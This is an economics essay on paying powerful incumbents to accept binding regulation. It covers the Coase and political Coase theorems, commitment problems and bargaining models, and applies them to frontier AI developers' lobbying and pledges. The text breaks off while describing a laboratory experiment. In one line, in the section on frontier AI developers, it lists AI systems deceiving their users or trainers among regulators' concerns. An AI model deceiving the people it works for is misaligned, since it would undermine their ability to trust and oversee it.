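# Paying incumbents to accept binding regulation, and the case of frontier AI developers

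## The parties, the payment and the rule

Governments sometimes pay powerful firms to stop opposing a law. The payment may be money or something only a government can give, such as a permit, a grace period or protection from lawsuits. Economists call this a side payment, which is anything of value that an actor receives in return for accepting a rule it would otherwise oppose. The recipients are usually incumbents, actors that gain from present arrangements and have enough power to block, delay or weaken changes to them. In return, they accept binding regulation, which is backed by legal penalties, unlike a promise that a firm may later drop.

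The practice is old, but it has a new application to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments have begun to supervise these companies, which have the means to resist.

### Who bargains, and why a majority may not be enough

A legislature writes the rule. It also controls most of what a firm might want in exchange, since changing liability law or overriding state laws takes a statute. A regulator, an agency that gets its powers from the legislature, turns the statute into detailed requirements and enforces them. The incumbent firms bear the cost of complying. The public suffers the harm that the rule would reduce and usually funds the side payment.

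Millions of people cannot negotiate with a company, so officials do it for them. *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021) surveys real bargains over pollution and finds that most of the substantial ones involved a government or an environmental group acting for a large population. This makes bargaining possible, but the public has to rely on agents who have their own elections and budgets to think about.

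A government can impose rules on firms, so it needs a reason to negotiate with them instead. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Ronald Coase (1960) called the government a "super-firm" of a special kind, because it can seize land or decree how the owner may use it, while a private company must buy the land it needs. In principle, a legislature with a bare majority can treat any firm this way.

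The vote is one of several stages, and a firm can act at all of them. Before the vote, it can lobby and fund the campaigns of its allies or of candidates running against its opponents. OpenAI and Anthropic, two frontier developers, and Nvidia, which makes the chips they use, each set a company record for federal lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives $1.53 million for OpenAI, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $2.15 million for Nvidia. Three years earlier, Anthropic had just registered to lobby and spent at least $50,000 in the quarter, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023).

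These are still small sums for such companies. Nvidia's market value is close to $6 trillion, and UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) notes that Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) rightly points out that a declared expense does not show that any decision changed. The aims of the spending are more informative than its size. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the lobbying was "as much about deterring regulation" as about winning an industrial policy that supports AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). If she is right, the firms are asking the same policymakers for less regulation and more support, so policymakers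 may be able to offer the support in exchange for the firms accepting regulation.

Litigation follows the vote because a statute's wording rarely settles its meaning. Deryugina and colleagues list American environmental disputes that went to the Supreme Court over words as plain as "discharge", "fill material" and "navigable waterway". A firm that sues over such a word can delay compliance for years even if it loses. It can also leave, or threaten to, and take jobs and tax revenue with it. This threat probably influences a single state more than a national government, since moving to another state is easier than moving abroad.

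A firm's knowledge also matters, because a regulator that understands a technology less well than the firm does may write a rule that misses its target. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) complain of the government's "dearth of technical expertise" in frontier AI and give the example of SB 1047, a California bill of 2024. The bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered AI models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, on the assumption that more computing in training means more capability and more danger. In the same year OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasons at length before it answers. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold. A firm's willing help might have produced a better threshold, though the firm might equally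 have used its knowledge to argue for one that suited it.

In some industries, incumbents can block a rule. The economists Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins studied oil companies that drew on the same field and could not agree on how to share it. Libecap and Wiggins concluded that the companies had enough influence to stop the state from intervening, according to a summary by Deryugina and colleagues.

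### The Coase theorem

The argument for paying such firms comes from Coase, who was writing about smoke and cattle. Most economists before him followed Arthur Pigou, who held that the state should tax activities that harm others, such as a factory whose smoke damages its neighbours. Coase replied that banning the smoke would harm the factory too, so the question is which harm to avoid.

Suppose a factory's smoke costs one neighbour 100 a year, and a filter would cost the factory 30. If the law gives the neighbour a right to clean air, the factory fits the filter because that costs less than paying 100 in damages. If the law lets the factory smoke, the neighbour offers it more than 30 to fit the filter, and it accepts. The law decides who pays, but not whether the air is clean. If the filter instead costs 130, the factory goes on smoking under either law. If it must compensate the neighbour,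 it pays the 100, and if it need not, the neighbour won't spend 130 to avoid a loss of 100.

In Coase's example, a farmer clears $2 from a strip of land, and a cattle-raiser must pay the farmer $3 for the crops his herd would trample there. The cattle-raiser will pay anything below $3 to have the land left unplanted, and the farmer will accept anything above $2. They strike a deal at a price that depends on how well each bargains.

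The general proof is short. Let h be the amount of smoke, φ₁(h) the factory's benefit from it and φ₂(h) the neighbour's welfare, which falls as h rises. Left alone, the factory picks h*, the level at which φ₁ is highest. If the neighbour holds the right to clean air, it can sell permission to smoke for a payment T. It then chooses h and T to maximise

φ₂(h) + T, subject to φ₁(h) − T ≥ φ₁(0).

The condition means that the factory must do at least as well as it would with no smoke at all. The neighbour will charge as much as the factory can bear, so T = φ₁(h) − φ₁(0), and the neighbour in effect maximises

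φ₁(h) + φ₂(h) − φ₁(0).

If the factory holds the right instead, it receives the payment and the last term becomes φ₁(h*). The term is constant in both cases, so it does not affect the best choice of h. The parties therefore settle on the level of smoke that maximises their joint benefit, whoever holds the right.

This is the Coase theorem, and it depends on strong assumptions. Each side must know what the outcome is worth to the other and act rationally on that knowledge. The payment must not change what either side wants, and neither side may value a right more because it already holds it. Bargaining must cost nothing, and a court must be ready to enforce the result. Coase did not think the world met these conditions. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) credited George Stigler with naming the theorem and called the theorem a "stepping stone" towards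 the study of economies in which negotiation, contracts and inspection are all costly.

Still, the theorem has done well in laboratory experiments. In 1982 Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer gave one participant the right to choose the payoffs for a small group and let the others offer a share of their earnings in exchange for a different choice. When everyone knew the payoffs and one person held the right, 89.5% of 114 decisions produced the largest total payoff. The rate was substantially lower when participants had limited information and two people held the right jointly. The experimenters enforced every contract, but nobody does this for deals with a legislature.

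Payments to polluters also occur outside the laboratory, and Deryugina and colleagues describe several cases. The city council of Santa Maria, California, taxed the residents near a foul-smelling feedlot and used the money to pay the owner to close it. In 1972 four governments agreed to compensate a French potash mine for the profits it would lose by dumping less chloride in the Rhine. The Netherlands, which was downstream and suffered the damage, paid 34% of the cost, and France, which owned the mine, paid 30%. The talks went so badly that the Dutch recalled their ambassador, but the deal held and the parties revised it in 1991.

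The political Coase theorem extends this reasoning from neighbours to lawmakers and those who can obstruct them.

### Gains that could compensate, and gains that do

The same example works with a rule instead of a filter. The rule is worth 100 to the public and costs an incumbent firm 30. If the government imposes it without compensating the firm, the public gains 100, the firm loses 30, and society as a whole is 70 better off.

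The rule is not a Pareto improvement, a change that benefits somebody and harms nobody, because it harms the firm. It comfortably passes a looser test, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead. Economists call a change that passes this test a potential Pareto improvement, or a Kaldor-Hicks improvement after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed the test in 1939. The compensation doesn't have to be paid, so the rule passes even if the firm receives nothing.

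Kaldor had in mind the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which hurt British landowners and helped people who bought bread. He wrote that whether the landowners should be compensated was "a political question" outside the economist's competence (quoted in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law). Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, was less comfortable with leaving losers uncompensated. He observed that most reforms whose losers could have been compensated had gone through without compensation, and that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims". He wanted economists to consider each reform together with some degree of compensation, and to count what the compensation would cost.

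The looser test is not much use to a government that needs the firm's consent. A firm gains nothing if the public could compensate it but doesn't, so it will fight just as hard. If the public pays the firm an amount s, the firm's net gain is s − 30 and the public's is 100 − s. Both are positive when s is between 30 and 100. The total gain is 70 for any s, and a payment of 65 would split it equally.

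That range assumes that a payment costs the public exactly what the firm receives, and that there will be no rule without a deal. If waste in taxes and administration means the public gives up 1.25 for every unit the firm receives, the most it can afford to pay the firm falls from 100 to 80. If both sides instead see an even chance of the rule passing without a deal, the firm expects to lose 15 by refusing, so it will accept anything above that. The public expects to gain 50 without paying, so it will offer no more than 50. Even a firm that intends to settle therefore has a reason to lobby against the rule, because the less likely the rule is to pass anyway, the more the firm can expect to be paid.

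The example also measures everything in one unit, which real rules do not allow. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that when a change brings more of one good and less of another, the winners may be able to compensate the losers, but if the change were reversed, the new winners might also be able to compensate the new losers. Where a rule trades safety against profit, people can dispute the figures 100 and 30.

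### What counts as a side payment

Governments have several things to offer besides money.

- Cash includes grants, tax relief and the purchase of a business that the rule would close. European politicians who tightened limits on nitrate and odour from farms have promised to make the farmers whole.
- Free permits suit rules that cap total pollution and demand a permit for each unit of it. The government gives the permits to existing polluters when it could have sold them, and a firm that does not need all of its permits can sell the rest.
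- Delay or exemption lets existing firms comply later than newcomers, or never. The public goes on bearing some of the harm, and new competitors face a cost that the incumbents escape.
- Limits on liability reduce what a firm owes to people it injures, often through a safe harbour, which protects the firm if it meets stated conditions. The future victims pay.
- Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. The firm answers to one set of rules, and the states lose the power to write others.
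- Procurement makes the government a customer. Tony Samp, a lobbyist whose clients include OpenAI, described the US government as a "gigantic potential customer" in remarks relayed by PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025).

Non-cash payments appeal to legislators partly because many of them, unlike cash, do not appear in a budget where voters can see them. The cost of a liability limit belongs in s, even though the limit may look free on the day it passes.

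A side payment is not a bribe in the ordinary sense of a private benefit to an official in return for a public act. It goes from the public to the firm, and the legislature can grant it openly, by statute. The distinction is less clear when the firm has also financed the campaigns of the legislators who vote on the payment.

Compensation that the law requires also differs from a side payment. The US Constitution obliges the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate guarantees payment to farmers whose sheep are killed by wolves. These owners have a right to the money whether or not they consent to the loss. A firm that takes a side payment may have no right to carry on as before, only the ability to obstruct regulation. Deryugina and colleagues make a related distinction between a government that tightens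 a standard and compensates the polluters, where the parties are bargaining over who will hold the right, and Coase's examples, where the law has already settled that.

Paying incumbents to accept regulation can look like extortion. Coase saw the problem in his example of a cattle-raiser, who has a reason to enlarge his herd if he expects payment for each animal he gives up. Coase thought this was only a manoeuvre before the agreement and would not affect the eventual size of the herd. A legislature has more reason to worry, because other firms will be watching what the first one got.

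### Frontier AI developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan count between five and ten frontier developers in the United States, building systems that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Regulators' concerns include large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and AI systems that deceive the people who use or train them. Oversight can mean disclosure, where a developer reports its safety plans, test results and accidents; audits, where outsiders check those reports; approval, where a model needs permission before release; or a power to halt, where officials can stop a model's development or use. The United States came close to using a power to halt in June 2026, when it imposed export controls to stop the spread of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts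 on lobbying in US* (2026). The administration later lifted its restrictions, Kommersant's *FT* (2026) reports. On 29 September, all five companies and Nvidia promised at the White House to adopt internal controls, board supervision and external audits. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", Infobae reports, but it is a pledge of self-regulation, not binding regulation.

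## The political Coase theorem

In the example above, a rule is worth 100 to the public and costs a firm 30. The political Coase theorem predicts that the government will adopt such a rule even if the firm has the power to block it, because some payment leaves both sides better off. More generally, the theorem holds that political actors who face no obstacles to bargaining will agree on efficient policies, whoever holds power, and divide the gains through side payments.

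The economist Daron Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, rejects the theorem as a description of the world but states it clearly. He writes a society's output as

Y = F(X, P),

where X stands for circumstances that the society takes as given, such as its geography, and P for its policies and institutions. For any X there is at least one best policy, P*(X), which makes Y as large as possible. Suppose the society has some other policy. A switch to P*(X) would raise output. If the switch harms nobody, no government has a reason to refuse it. If it harms somebody, it is still a potential Pareto improvement, so the winners can pay the losers and keep the rest. As long as P falls short of the best policy, somebody can profit by arranging the change. In the example, P is either "no rule" or "rule", and a society without the rule forgoes 70.

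### Why competition might produce efficient policy

The theorem does not need a benevolent government. In *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, the economist Gary Becker (1983) described politics as a contest in which taxes and subsidies depend on how much pressure each group exerts. If a subsidy becomes more wasteful, so that taxpayers lose $2 instead of $1.25 for every $1 an industry receives, they have more reason to resist it, and the industry finds it harder to win. Wasteful policies are therefore at a disadvantage. Becker used this mechanism to explain why governments both correct market failures and favour the powerful.

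In this contest the public can win without paying the firm. The public stands to gain 100 and the firm to lose only 30, so if each side presses in proportion to its stake, the government adopts the rule. But the result also depends on how well each group turns its stake into pressure. Millions of people with a little to gain each may press only a quarter as hard, per unit at stake, as one firm with a lobbying office. The public's 100 then counts as 25, less than the firm's 30, and the public has to pay the firm to get the rule. Acemoglu credits Becker's paper and its sequel, *Public policies, pressure groups, and dead weight costs* (1985), with identifying a force towards efficient policies, which is weaker than a guarantee.

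Donald Wittman, another economist, went further, claiming in 1989 that "democratic markets work as well as economic markets". In his book *The Myth of Democratic Failure* (1995), he searches Congress, government agencies and pressure groups for the features of an efficient market, such as informed participants and rights that are easy to transfer. If politics works this way, a party that ignores a gain of 70 gives its rival something to offer voters. A hostile review in Mises Daily points out that the book retreats to the claim that "both political and economic markets work well", and complains that Wittman hardly describes his standard of comparison. The complaint has some merit, since anyone can call a failed bargain efficient by counting whatever obstructed it as a real cost. Acemoglu argues that Wittman's reasoning relies so little on democratic institutions that it could apply to dictatorships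 too. If so, a dictatorship that knowingly impoverishes its country is evidence against it.

*Efficiency, Welfare, and Political Competition* (Bierbrauer and Boyer, 2015) also gives a formal argument for Wittman's side. It models politicians who care only about their share of the vote and can offer special favours to parts of the electorate. In the only equilibrium where all politicians follow the same strategy, their policies produce the largest possible total benefit, even though they cannot observe what individual voters want. The favours are in effect side payments to voters, but a company has no vote, so this argument does not explain how a government would overcome the company's opposition.

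Political competition may also waste effort in reaching a good policy. In McMurray's *The Invisible Hand of Politics* (2025), each citizen pulls policy towards a preferred point and loses utility equal to the square of the effort. If everyone is equally good at pulling, policy settles close to the average of the preferred points, which is also the best outcome for the citizens as a whole. Suppose one citizen wants policy at 0, another wants it at 10, and it starts at 5. If each pulls with an effort of 5, they lose 25 each, or 50 in total, and policy stays at 5. Neither can safely stop, because policy would then move towards the other's preferred point. If one of them were better at pulling, policy would move towards that citizen's preferred point. A deal that ended a lobbying fight would avoid this waste and leave both sides more to share, though McMurray notes that an agreement to stop pulling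 would lack credibility.

### How bargaining sets the price

Suppose the public and the firm do sit down to negotiate. Any payment s between 30 and 100 would suit both, and economists often predict the actual figure with a formula that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It starts from each side's outside option, which is what that side gets if there is no deal, and picks the payment that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. A later version adds a number θ, between 0 and 1, for the public's share of the bargaining power. The payment then maximises

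(100 − s)^θ × (s − 30)^(1−θ),

and the solution is

s = 100 − 70θ.

If bargaining power is equal (θ = 0.5), the payment is 65 and each side gains 35. If θ is 0.8, the payment falls to 44 and the public keeps 56 of the total gain of 70. If θ is 0.2, the payment is 86 and the firm keeps 56. The government adopts the rule in every case. Acemoglu gets the same result for a ruler and citizens who can make enforceable promises. Power determines how much the ruler collects, but the citizens invest the efficient amount regardless.

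The payment depends on the outside options as much as on θ. In the earlier case, where the rule had an even chance of passing without a deal, equal bargaining power gives a payment of 32.5. If the firm can ensure that the rule would fail without a deal, the payment doubles to 65.

If payments waste nothing, bargaining power affects only how the gain is split. If the public gives up 1.25 for each unit the firm receives, the government still adopts the rule, but the total gain is smaller. With equal bargaining power, the payment is 55 and the total gain falls from 70 to 56.25. A firm with more bargaining power gets a larger payment, so more is wasted. The total gain is 62.5 if the public has all the bargaining power and 50 if the firm has it.

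Both sides should therefore want the least wasteful form of payment, yet governments often use wasteful ones. *Government Gains from Self-Restraint* (Drazen and Limão, 2004) offers one explanation, a model in which a government bargains better if it first caps the efficient, lump-sum payments it can make to lobbies. Once it reaches the cap, it pays the rest in less efficient subsidies. Becker and Mulligan (1998), in *Deadweight Costs and the Size of Government*, argue that an inefficient tax or spending programme can leave taxpayers better off because it provokes more resistance to the growth of government. By the same logic, a legislature that found an efficient way to pay firms might soon pay many more of them.

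A rule's supporters may also need to buy the consent of many legislators. Suppose three legislators decide by majority, and the rule is worth 100 to the first one's district and costs the other two districts 15 each. The first legislator needs only one more vote and could offer 16 for it. Whoever accepts would gain only 1, so the remaining opponent could win the vote back by offering 2. In Lazrak and Zhang's *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency* (2025), such a reform passes securely only when its supporters cover the opponents' combined loss, which here is 30. The result requires promises that are enforceable, depend on how the vote goes, and cannot be withdrawn without the recipient's consent. Lazrak and Zhang compare these promises to amendments in Congress, which take effect only if the whole bill passes. A side payment to a firm can work the same way if the same bill contains the rule.

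### Who takes part in the bargain

So far the public has been a party to the bargain. The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman studied what happens when some of the people affected have no organisation to bid for them. In *Electoral Competition and Special Interest Politics* (1994), two parties choose their positions on some issues to attract both voters and campaign contributions. A simpler form of their approach has one government, already in office. Each organised group tells it how much the group would contribute under each possible policy. The government then picks the policy with the highest value of

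contributions + a × social welfare,

where a is the weight it gives to welfare, perhaps because voters may punish it at the next election.

If only the firm is organised, it has to contribute at least 70a to get the government to block the rule, because blocking it costs society 70. The firm will contribute if 70a is less than the 30 it would lose under the rule. If a is 0.2, a contribution of 14 stops a rule that would have left society 70 better off. If the public were organised too, it could bid up to 100, and the firm could not match it.

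The first outcome is efficient in the narrow sense that no other policy would make the firm and the government jointly better off. What an organised group stands to gain or lose counts fully in the bidding, but everyone else's interests count only through a.

Randall Holcombe (2018) argues in *The Coase Theorem, Applied to Markets and Government* that politics normally works through bargaining among a small group. The 535 members of Congress are few enough to know one another and bargain easily. Lobbyists, agency heads and company executives can join them, partly because they can offer campaign money, jobs or other benefits. These people reach bargains that suit them. Everyone else is like someone who lives near a steel mill but had no say in the contract between the mill and its customers. Holcombe grants that some of the resulting policies are good for nearly everyone, but nothing in the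 bargaining ensures it.

Side payments can therefore produce bad rules as well as good ones, so a deal between a government and a firm is not in itself evidence that the rule is efficient. In the example, the public should never give up more than 100. But legislators might agree to a liability limit that costs future accident victims 120, because the victims don't yet know who they are and nobody represents them in the negotiations.

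Holcombe thinks Acemoglu is right about politics but wrong to treat what he describes as a failure of the Coase theorem. Holcombe takes the theorem to mean that when resources do not go to their best use, high bargaining costs are the reason. Acemoglu treats it as a prediction that governments will adopt worthwhile rules, which can turn out false. Holcombe's reading is close to true by definition, and it helps only if one can identify the obstacle that stopped a government from adopting such a rule.

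### Bargains, beliefs and conflict

Acemoglu sorts explanations of policy into three groups. Suppose a country does not have the rule in the example.

- **Efficient bargaining.** The rule suits other countries but not this one, perhaps because it would cost firms here 130. This is the political Coase theorem.
- **Differences of belief.** Officials want the best policy but misjudge circumstances that are uncertain, and they think, say, that the harm is only 20. They choose whatever maximises expected output given their beliefs. Acemoglu calls this the modified political Coase theorem.
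- **Social conflict.** The people in power know that the rule would benefit the country and block it because they would lose by it.

To test the first explanation, Acemoglu looked for places with similar circumstances whose policies differed for reasons that had no direct effect on output. European colonies are one example. Europeans built institutions that protected property, including their own, where they settled in large numbers, but elsewhere they often built institutions for extracting resources. Disease greatly influenced where they settled. Before 1850, annual deaths per 1,000 settlers ranged from 8.55 in New Zealand to 49 in India, 130 in Jamaica and around 500 in West Africa. Local people had more immunity, so the same diseases should have had little direct effect on output today. In Bengal and Madras, annual deaths per 1,000 were 11 and 13 among native troops, compared with 70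 to 170 among British troops.

Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson found that former colonies where more settlers died now protect property less well and are poorer. Their estimates imply that institutions as good as Chile's could eventually raise Nigeria's income as much as sevenfold.

The other comparison is between the two Koreas, which had the same language and culture when the country split. At the time, the North produced almost four times as much heavy industrial output as the South. In 1950 each had an income of about $770 per person, in 1990 dollars. Shortly before Soviet aid to the North ended, income per person was $2,841 in the North and $8,704 in the South. Acemoglu's latest figures are $1,183 for the North and $12,152 for the South.

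Honest error may explain part of these gaps. Acemoglu concedes that North Korea's leaders may at first have believed in their policies. By the 1980s the policies had plainly failed, but the leaders kept them because the system served them well. The colonial evidence is harder to explain by beliefs, because English Puritans made opposite choices in different colonies. One group founded Massachusetts Bay in 1630. At about the same time, another group settled Providence Island in the Caribbean, where they adopted slavery immediately and made much of their money by raiding Spanish ships.

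This is strong evidence against the general claim that societies do not leave large gains unclaimed, but much weaker evidence about a single regulation. Acemoglu chose cases in which outsiders imposed the institutions because that makes cause and effect easier to separate. A firm and a legislature share a constitution and a court system, unlike a colony and its conquerors. The stakes are also smaller, since a firm that accepts an audit does not usually risk everything it has. Acemoglu observes that government plays a different role in the economy in the United States and Britain than in continental Europe, yet economic performance does not differ much, which is consistent with the theorem. By "refuting" the theorem, he means only finding large inefficiencies in some societies, not showing that nothing pushes policy towards efficiency.

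The prosperity of rich democracies does not prove the theorem either. A country can be rich and still lack many worthwhile rules, because a missed gain in one industry barely affects national income. The only way to tell how often governments and firms reach deals is to examine the record of individual deals.

### What the theorem requires

The prediction depends on much the same conditions as the original Coase theorem, and any of them can fail for a particular rule. Each extra party may hold out for more. If the public does not know the firm's costs, a firm that would settle for 30 may claim to need 90.

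The winners also need the means to pay. The public's gain of 100 may consist of avoided accidents, which bring no money into the treasury. Acemoglu's model avoids this problem by allowing taxes that cause no economic waste. A real legislature has to tax, borrow or offer something other than cash, and each option has drawbacks.

Finally, the parties need enforceable promises, and even these can do harm. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate this with a version of the game of chicken, building on earlier work by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie. Two drivers head towards each other. If only the first swerves, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2. If only the second swerves, the first gets 2 and the second gets nothing. If they crash, each loses 10. The first driver now makes a binding promise to pay the second 20 if the first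 alone swerves. Swerving alone would now be worse for the first driver than crashing, so the second has to swerve. The first driver gains 1 and never pays the 20, but the total falls from 3 to 2. Geffner and colleagues prove that in most games the players can avoid such losses by committing small amounts over several rounds and continuing only while everyone agrees.

That solution still needs someone to enforce each commitment. The state enforces commitments between two companies, but no outside body can force the state to pay when it is a party to the deal.

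## Why promised payments may not be believed

Most side payments take years to deliver. A tax credit may run for a decade, a limit on liability matters only when somebody sues, and preemption has value only while Congress leaves it in place. But the firm usually has to drop its opposition and accept the rule at the start, so it will want to know who can make the government keep its promise.

Acemoglu argues that nobody can force a government to keep its promises, and he considers this the main reason the political Coase theorem fails. Economists call it a commitment problem when a deal fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break its promise, and the other side knows it. A firm may refuse a deal even if the minister offering it fully intends to pay, because somebody else will be minister when the payment is due.

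### The double commitment problem

When a ruler taxes so heavily that citizens produce almost nothing, both sides could gain from a deal. The ruler could stay in power and promise to tax less, but a ruler who still commands the army can raise the tax again as soon as the harvest is in. Alternatively, the ruler could step down in return for a pension, but the citizens would then command the army, and the former ruler could not make them pay.

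Acemoglu describes a double commitment problem. People who hold power cannot bind themselves to restraint while they keep it, and once they give it up, they cannot enforce the payment they were promised in return.

*The Political Coase Theorem* (Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, 2014) illustrates the first half with England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, a case studied by Douglass North and Barry Weingast. Before the revolution, Parliament would not grant the king new taxes because he could spend the money largely as he chose. He could not borrow either, because nobody could make him repay. The Crown therefore resorted to very inefficient sources of revenue, such as selling monopoly licences. After the revolution, the king could no longer dissolve Parliament, and judges no longer served at his pleasure. He also knew that two earlier kings had lost their thrones. Having less power made his promises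 more believable.

### Acemoglu's ruler and citizens

Acemoglu turns this story into a model in which the same events repeat every year.

1. The ruler decides whether to keep power or hand it to the citizens for good. If enforceable contracts exist, the two sides sign them now.
2. The citizens choose how much effort to invest. They also choose whether to work openly, where the ruler can tax them, or informally, where he cannot.
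3. The ruler sees what they have produced and sets the tax. If he has given up power, the citizens decide how much to pay him instead.
4. Everyone consumes what they have.
5. If the ruler is still in power, a rival replaces him with probability q.

The trouble arises because the citizens invest (step 2) before the ruler decides how much of the result to take (step 3).

Citizens who put effort e into open work produce e^(1−α) at a cost to themselves of (1 − α)e, where α is between 0 and 1. The surplus of output over cost is largest at e = 1, where it equals α. Informal work is less productive, yielding b^α × e^(1−α), where b is below 1, and its largest possible surplus is αb. Moving from informal work to full effort in open work therefore raises the surplus by α(1 − b) a year. The ruler also collects an income R from natural resources whatever the citizens do. R affects the thresholds below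 only if the citizens can remove a ruler who breaks his promise.

If α = 0.5 and b = 0.8, open work at full effort produces 1 and costs 0.5, leaving 0.5. Informal work produces 0.8 and costs 0.4, leaving 0.4. Open work therefore gains the citizens 0.1 a year, but to get this gain they must expose an output of 1 to seizure by the ruler.

If the ruler can bind himself, he promises to take no more than 0.1 of that output. The citizens keep the rest, so they work openly at full effort. If only the citizens can bind themselves, the ruler hands over power and they pay him an agreed amount each year. They again work at full effort, because nobody will confiscate what they produce. In both cases society obtains the whole gain, as the political Coase theorem predicts.

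Suppose neither side can bind itself. At step 3 the output already exists, and if nothing the ruler does now affects next year, he takes all of it. The citizens foresee this at step 2 and work informally. The ruler doesn't step down, because he foresees that the citizens would then pay him nothing. The gain of 0.1 is lost every year, even though everybody knows about it and would like to share it.

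Repetition can rescue the deal. Suppose that the citizens work openly as long as the ruler has never taken more than the agreed tax, and retreat to informal work for ever if he does. The ruler can now seize an output of 1 once or collect 0.1 every year. His choice depends on his discount factor β, which is the value today of receiving 1 next year. A patient ruler has a β close to 1. A payment of 0.1 every year, starting now, is worth 0.1/(1 − β) to him, and this is at least 1 when β is 0.90 or more. In general, the efficient outcome can survive if

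1 − β ≤ α(1 − b).

An agreement of this kind is self-enforcing. Each side keeps it because breaking it would cost more than it gains.

A ruler who may lose power has less to look forward to. If a rival replaces him with probability q each year, the condition becomes

1 − β(1 − q) ≤ α(1 − b).

With q at 0.05, β must be at least about 0.947 to keep the ruler from seizing the output. With q at 0.10, no β below 1 is high enough, so even an extremely patient ruler would seize it. If contracts were enforceable, q would not affect efficiency.

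Just below the threshold, a smaller deal is still possible. The citizens can invest less than full effort, which leaves the ruler less to steal. With α = 0.5, b = 0.8 and q = 0, this works only in the narrow range of β between about 0.894 and 0.90. At β = 0.897, the ruler would still keep his word if the citizens' effort were as high as 0.93. The citizens would prefer about 0.80, because they would do any extra work and the ruler would get the benefit. Giving the citizens more bargaining power therefore reduces output, which cannot happen under the political Coase theorem.

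Acemoglu concludes from this that a tax may be needed to keep output low enough not to tempt the ruler. Each citizen, acting alone, would invest up to full effort, since one person's output is too small to tempt him, but their combined output would. In this case, a tax that rises with income, at a rate of roughly 10%, would hold effort at 0.80. This is another possible reason for wasteful taxes and payments, besides those in the bargaining models above, though Acemoglu admits that its practical importance is unclear.

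He also considers checks and balances. Let p be the probability that the citizens can easily remove a ruler who has broken his promise, before he enjoys the proceeds. If R is zero and p is 0.5, the β required for efficiency falls from 0.90 to 0.80. A positive R lowers it further, because a ruler who is removed loses that income too. The threat of removal makes a promise more credible if removal depends on breaking the promise, but less credible otherwise. Elections have both effects, since voters may punish a broken promise but mostly vote on other things.

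In the model, a deal is harder to sustain when the party in power is impatient, expects to lose power soon, or can gain a lot at once by breaking its word. These patterns are more useful than the exact thresholds, which should not be read as forecasts because few governments can confiscate everything and few citizens can punish them forever. Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because universal distrust remains an equilibrium at any β.

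### The firm and the state as rulers

Both parties to a regulatory bargain resemble Acemoglu's ruler, in different ways.

The firm is in a similar position to a ruler who gives up power in return for a pension. Its leverage is greatest before the vote, when it can still delay or weaken the bill. Once the law has passed, an agency hires inspectors, other firms adapt, and voters get used to the protection, so a threat to block the rule carries little weight. Some rules also directly reduce the firm's political influence. If the payment is due over the following ten years, the firm has to collect it from a government that no longer needs its consent.

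The state resembles a ruler who stays in power and promises restraint. The firm rebuilds its operations to comply, which corresponds to the citizens' effort, and the legislature then decides whether to keep paying. In a democracy, q is roughly the chance that the present majority loses office. Control of the US House of Representatives changed hands five times from the 1994 election through the 2022 election, or about once every six years, so that chance is not small. A new majority may honour the old one's promises, but it did not make them and gets little credit for keeping them.

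The rule from the earlier example, worth 100 to the public and costing the firm 30, shows how much this matters. The government offers the firm 2 a year, starting now, and the firm's discount factor is 0.95. If the firm is certain that every government will pay, the offer is worth

2 / (1 − 0.95) = 40,

and it accepts. If it believes that the payment has only a 0.9 chance of surviving from each year to the next, the offer is worth

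2 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 13.8,

and it refuses. A yearly risk of only 10% removes almost two-thirds of the value.

The government could offer more. The firm would accept 4.35 a year, which is worth 30 to it even with the risk. But if the government means to pay every year, this would cost the public 87, out of a benefit of 100. If the firm put the chance of survival below about 0.88, it would demand more than 5 a year, and the public would lose from the deal if it expected to keep paying.

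If the public shares the firm's pessimism, its expected cost is also only 30, so a shared and fixed risk of default need not prevent a bargain. But the risk is unlikely to stay fixed. A payment of 4.35 is a more attractive target for the next majority than a payment of 2, so raising the amount to cover the risk may also raise the risk. A government would also find it awkward to defend a high price by saying that its successors will probably not pay it.

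### A laboratory test

Galiani and colleagues simplified Acemoglu's model into a game played on computers. In 2012, 160 students at the Universidad de San Andrés in Argentina played it in ten sessions of 16. Half played the ruler and half the citizen, but the instructions called them only player 1 and player 2. Each student played two practice rounds and four paid ones, never with the same partner twice in a row. They earned $22.50 on average.

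A round begins with the citizen promising to pay the ruler a transfer if the ruler gives up the power to tax. The ruler then either gives up that power or keeps it and promises a tax. The citizen chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which produces an income of 0.5 + 2e and leaves leisure worth (1 − e²)/2. The players' combined payoff is 2.5 at full effort and 1 at no effort. The computer determines whether the promised transfer, or the promised tax if the ruler kept the power, is binding. If it is not, the player who now holds power may choose a new amount.

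The four versions of the game differed only in how likely the promises were to bind.

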